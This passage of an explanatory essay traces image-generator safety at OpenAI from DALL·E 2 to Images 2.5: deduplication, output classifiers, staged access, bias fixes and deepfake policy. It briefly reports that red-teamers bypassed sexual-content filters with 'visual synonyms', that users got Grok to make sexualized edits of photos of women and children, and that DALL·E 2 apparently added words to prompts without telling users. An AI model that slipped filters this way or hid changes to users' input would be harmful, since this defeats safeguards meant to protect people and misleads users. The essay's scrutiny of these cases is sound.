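OpenAI removed far more data because earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which could violate copyright or expose private photographs. To measure how often this happened, the team generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and compared them with the originals. They found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%.

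Almost all the copies were simple graphics, and every one had close duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include the same drawing of a clock set to one, two and three o'clock. The team decided to find groups of similar images and keep one from each.

Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the team sorted the images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial on part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs with 1,024 clusters. Some pairs were split between clusters, so the team repeated the sorting on different random samples, which moved the boundaries. With five such sortings, they found 97% of the pairs.

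Removing duplicate images cut the dataset by almost a quarter, about five times as much as the filters for sex and violence. The team worried about losing useful variation, since pictures of a clock at different hours might help a model learn to show the time. But in a test, people slightly preferred images from a model trained without the duplicates. When the team repeated its test for copied training images with 50,000 captions, it found none, even after comparing each generated image with the entire training set.

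Removing duplicate images has the best evidence behind it of all the changes to the data. OpenAI measured how often the model copied training images before and after the change, which also slightly improved image quality. After duplicates were removed, OpenAI found no copies in 50,000 generated images, so the true rate for the kind of captions tested is probably below 0.006%. The result tells us less about other prompts, and OpenAI acknowledged that removing duplicates does not fully explain why models memorize images.

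### Looser filters and more checks on the output

OpenAI partly reversed its preference for removing too much with DALL·E 3, the next system in the series. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and made it less biased against generating women.

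An early version of DALL·E 3 could still make sexual images, and sometimes made suggestive ones in response to innocent prompts, especially prompts about women. OpenAI relied on several other measures to prevent this, including a classifier that checks every finished picture rather than the training data. Like GLIDE's people filter, the classifier is a small model on top of CLIP's image features. If it flags a picture, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the denoising away from such content. This is a version of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. On a set of prompts that tended to produce unintended sexual images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7% in the released version.

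A check on the output is easier to improve than a filter on the training data, because the company can change it without retraining the image generator. It also doesn't reduce the number of women in the training data. But it works only while the company runs the system, since anyone who has the weights can leave the check out. Friedrich and colleagues therefore consider changes made during training more durable for published models. This is true if users only run the model, but Creţu and colleagues' results show that it isn't if users are willing to train the model further. Even well-meant training can weaken the protection. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on attractive, entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

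By 2026, OpenAI was publishing much less about its data. Its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the filtering in three sentences. The company reduces personal information in the training data and uses classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. The card does not report how many images OpenAI removed or whether the filters changed how often women appear, though OpenAI had discussed both for DALL·E 2. OpenAI released a newer model in November, and by then people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

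Most of the September card is about checks on prompts and finished pictures. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, one of the two Images 2.5 models made a safe picture in 10.4% of attempts, the checks blocked 89.1%, and a forbidden picture got through in 0.52%. Because some checks stop a prompt before the model draws anything, we can't tell from these figures how much the filtering of the training data contributed.

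## Who got access to DALL·E 2, and did the limits answer the critics?

Unlike GLIDE (filtered), DALL·E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers, so the company could choose who used it, refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI expanded access in stages during 2022 and relaxed its rules on faces.

| Date in 2022 | Who had access | What changed in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| February | 23 outside red-teamers | Testing only |
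| April 6 | About 400 people | No commercial use, no sharing of realistic faces |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | None |
| June 21 | As before | Users may share realistic faces of invented people |
| July 20 | Invitations to 1 million people on the waitlist | Commercial use allowed |
| September 19 | As before | Users may upload and edit photographs of real faces |
| September 28 | Anyone who signs up | No waitlist |

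### From 23 testers to everyone

DALL·E 2 was the first launch for which OpenAI brought in an outside red team, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The testers found they could get past the defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before the launch.

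Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that OpenAI followed one of the team's main suggestions, to give the system only to trusted users at first. Wired reported that some red-teamers had also advised releasing DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI kept that ability but asked early users not to share realistic images with faces.

Accounts differ on how many people first got access to DALL·E 2. Vox counted about 400, including OpenAI's employees and board members as well as hand-picked academics and creatives. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users". The smaller figure probably leaves out the staff, but it may also be wrong, since it comes from a timeline that puts the July beta in June.

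OpenAI was more cautious at first with DALL·E 2 than with GPT-3, its earlier text generator, which vetted companies could use commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox the year before that testing and release had so far happened at the same time and that this might have to change.

OpenAI had both safety and technical reasons to go slowly. Michigan Public (2022) reported that company officials feared disinformation and worried that too many simultaneous users would overwhelm the servers. In late September, PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) reported the end of the waitlist. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. In November, OpenAI let developers build the system into their own products, and its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022)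 reported more than 3 million users.

### The risks and the safeguards

Pamela Mishkin and her co-authors covered explicit images, stereotypes, harassment and disinformation in the system card. They warned that without enough safeguards, models like DALL·E 2 could produce many kinds of deceptive content and affect how much people trust images in general. The AI Incident Database reproduces this warning.

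Some of the card's examples of harassment are hard for any filter to catch. A user could edit a photograph to add or remove someone's hijab, put meat on a vegetarian's plate, or show a married person holding hands with a stranger. Nothing in such a picture is violent or sexual. The harm depends on who the person is, which the software has no way to determine.

OpenAI had already filtered the training data, and it added several checks on how people used the model. The content policy banned hate, harassment, violence, nudity and political images. A filter rejected prompts that seemed to break the policy, partly by looking for listed words such as "shooting", according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for misuse.

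The word filter was crude. *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a demonstration for a reporter in which the system refused to draw "a pig with the head of a sheep". OpenAI thought the combination of "pig" and "head" had probably set off a filter against bullying.

The limits on faces did more to address the harassment cases, because they kept real people's likenesses out of the system. By July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company was rejecting attempts to depict public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces. It also used "advanced techniques" to stop the model from making photorealistic faces of real people.

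OpenAI loosened these limits in two steps. In June it let testers share realistic faces of people who do not exist, as Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reported. A tester's post in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* dates that change to June 21. OpenAI continued to forbid uploads of real faces for another three months. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reported on September 20 that this ban had ended, but Gizmodo reproduced a user's September 19 post about the change, so OpenAI had lifted the ban by that day.

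In its email to users, OpenAI cited both new ways of detecting misuse and requests from people who wanted to try out hairstyles or edit the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had used the system to help patients picture their results. These are good uses, but the second change also brought back the harassment problem, because a filter for sexual, violent and political content won't catch a stranger added to a married person's photograph.

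### Deception and the 0.05% figure

In the DALL·E 2 paper, Ramesh, Dhariwal and their co-authors warned that as the technology matures, its images carry fewer signs of being generated, so people can more easily mistake fakes for real pictures and real pictures for fakes. They considered unCLIP riskier than GLIDE for this reason. They wrote that the risk also depends on how the model is deployed, including who has access and what safeguards are in place.

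Outside experts had the same worry. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told The New York Times that disinformation already existed online but that the new tools could greatly increase its scale. Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, told the newspaper that DALL·E 2 was not a product. At that stage, OpenAI responded to the worry by limiting access to a small group and putting a watermark in the corner of every picture.

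A corner watermark is easy to crop off. The limits on faces also don't prevent every kind of deception, because a fake picture of a flood or a bombed street can be convincing without a recognizable person in it. Michigan Public gave fake natural disasters and fake scenes from the war in Ukraine as examples of what OpenAI feared.

In its one published measurement, in May, OpenAI reported that users had made over 3 million images and that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared ones as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up fewer than about one in 6,700 downloaded or shared images.

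The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied the percentages to all 3 million images and calculated 450 violations. That figure is too high unless users downloaded or shared every image they made, and OpenAI did not publish how many they downloaded or shared.

The figure is decent evidence that early users rarely did anything OpenAI's systems recognized as forbidden, but much weaker evidence about misuse in general. OpenAI had picked these users or admitted them gradually from a waitlist, they knew the company was watching, and it had asked them not to share realistic faces. The figure also leaves out any image the systems failed to flag, and a deceptive picture of an ordinary-looking street might well go unflagged. A tiny rate can still mean many violations. If 0.015% of the 2 million images a day in September had broken the rules, that would have been 300 a day.

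### Bias and the July fix

The DALL·E 2 system card illustrated the bias problem with generated images of lawyers, mostly men, and flight attendants, mostly women. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer, and that much of the work was therefore being open with users about the remaining limitations. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said the field had no standard way to measure such bias, let alone fix it.

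In July OpenAI announced a partial fix. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender, the system around the model would now produce people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

This ratio can sound better than it is, because OpenAI gave no percentages. If 1% of users had seen diverse people before the change, 12% did afterwards. If 8% had, the figure rose to 96%. The starting figure can't have been more than about 8%, since 12 times a higher number would exceed 100%. So the evaluation shows how bad the problem had been, but a large majority of users may still have seen no diversity after the change.

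OpenAI did not explain how the fix worked. Researchers who experimented with the system noticed that it seemed to be secretly adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's prompts, according to a report summarized in the AI Incident Database. If so, the model's associations had not changed, and users were getting images based on altered prompts.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder gave the approach a lukewarm defense in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*. Fiesler's first response was that it was "better than nothing", and that one could argue that the output is what matters, since users don't see the rest. That seems right for someone who needs a picture of a firefighter, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on the model where the extra words aren't added.

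Later research suggests that the fix didn't reach everyone. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and three colleagues found that DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*. OpenAI had used "CEO" as its example when it described the fix in its beta announcement. The study also covered a version of Stable Diffusion from November 2022, so the researchers finished it well after July, though they may have made the DALL·E 2 pictures earlier. The fix may not have applied to the way they accessed the model, or it may have failed on these prompts. Either way, the 97% figure makes it hard to believe that OpenAI had largely solved the problem.

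### Did the preview speed up the competition?

Brundage argued for releasing the system to a small group by saying that much can't be predicted in advance, "so it's valuable to get in contact with reality". He also told Vox that some of OpenAI's researchers were eager to release it because they saw others catching up.

Vox replied that OpenAI already knew about many of the problems, so learning about them was a weak reason to launch. Vox had a point, since the system card described the bias in April, three months before the fix. But the preview did give OpenAI some useful information. Early users flagged biased and sensitive images, which the company used to design and test the fix, and their prompts helped it tune its filters.

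The stronger objection is that a preview shows competitors what is possible, even if few people are allowed to use it. OpenAI had anticipated this in its system card, which said that demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already used OpenAI's paper on the first DALL·E to build and release a simpler imitation.

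On August 22, 2022, less than five months after the DALL·E 2 preview began, the startup Stability AI openly released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that people could run on a home computer with a decent graphics card. Its makers had planned to screen the first users, but the weights leaked a few days before the release. The model came with an image safety filter that users could switch off.

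Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in an essay later that year that OpenAI shared responsibility for what people did with Stable Diffusion. They credited OpenAI for its safeguards and knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL·E 2 to make particularly offensive content, though their evidence was anecdotal, mostly posts by Reddit users who had tried and failed to make pornography. But in their view the safeguards achieved little overall, because OpenAI had provided a proof of concept and published many details of its method. Stability AI confirmed that DALL·E 2 had been a main source of inspiration.

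The technical history supports only part of this argument. Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion rather than unCLIP. Latent diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of an image, which takes much less computing. Robin Rombach and colleagues in Germany had published the method in December 2021, the same month as GLIDE and four months before the DALL·E 2 preview. Training Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, which many companies could afford. OpenAI's most direct contribution was CLIP, the network that encodes the captions, and it had released CLIP to the public in 2021.

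A competitor could have built Stable Diffusion without the DALL·E 2 paper, and something like it was probably coming anyway. But the preview may have brought it forward by attracting money and attention. Casper and colleagues accept that such generators were probably inevitable "but not this soon", and argue that even a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. Nobody knows how much sooner the preview made it happen, but a few months seems more plausible to me than a few years, given how much was already public.

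The competition also affected OpenAI's limits. Four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI allowed uploads of real faces, and about a week later it dropped the waitlist. Verdict linked the change on faces to less restricted competitors such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI said it made the change because its safeguards had improved, and the timing fits both explanations. A waitlist did much less to prevent misuse once people could download a comparable model.

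### Sexual deepfakes since 2022

The worst harms critics had predicted soon appeared, but with other systems. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, people were using it to make realistic pornography, and Reddit used its rules against intimate images made without consent to ban several forums devoted to AI-generated porn. Casper and colleagues pointed out that tools such as DreamBooth could teach an open model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. DALL·E 2's users could not retrain it this way because they never had its weights.

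But keeping a model on a company's servers doesn't by itself prevent such abuse. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualized edits of photographs of women and children. Grok ran on xAI's servers, as DALL·E 2 had run on OpenAI's, so xAI could have blocked the requests from the start. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation.

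Lawmakers have mostly targeted the people who make or spread the images and the websites that carry them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 went further by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one.

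OpenAI has alternately tightened and loosened its rules on depicting real people. It added further blocks on public figures with DALL·E 3 in 2023. When it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it let users depict adult public figures who had not opted out, and focused on blocking harmful uses of their likeness. For its video generator Sora 2, the company returned to its 2022 methods. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes a launch by limited invitation, with restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people.

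In September 2026, OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes, which the company's policies forbid. The system checks prompts and finished pictures. It also examines uploaded pictures together with the prompt, which gives it some chance of recognizing a malicious edit of an innocent photograph. OpenAI has replaced the old corner watermark with an invisible one and a record of the image's origin attached to the file.

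In OpenAI's test with adversarial prompts, forbidden political pictures got through in 0.35% of attempts with the main Images 2.5 model and 1.06% with Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI published no separate rate for deepfakes of real people. It counted fabricated or compromising pictures of them in a category that also included religious satire and attempts to trick the system, where 1.64% got through.
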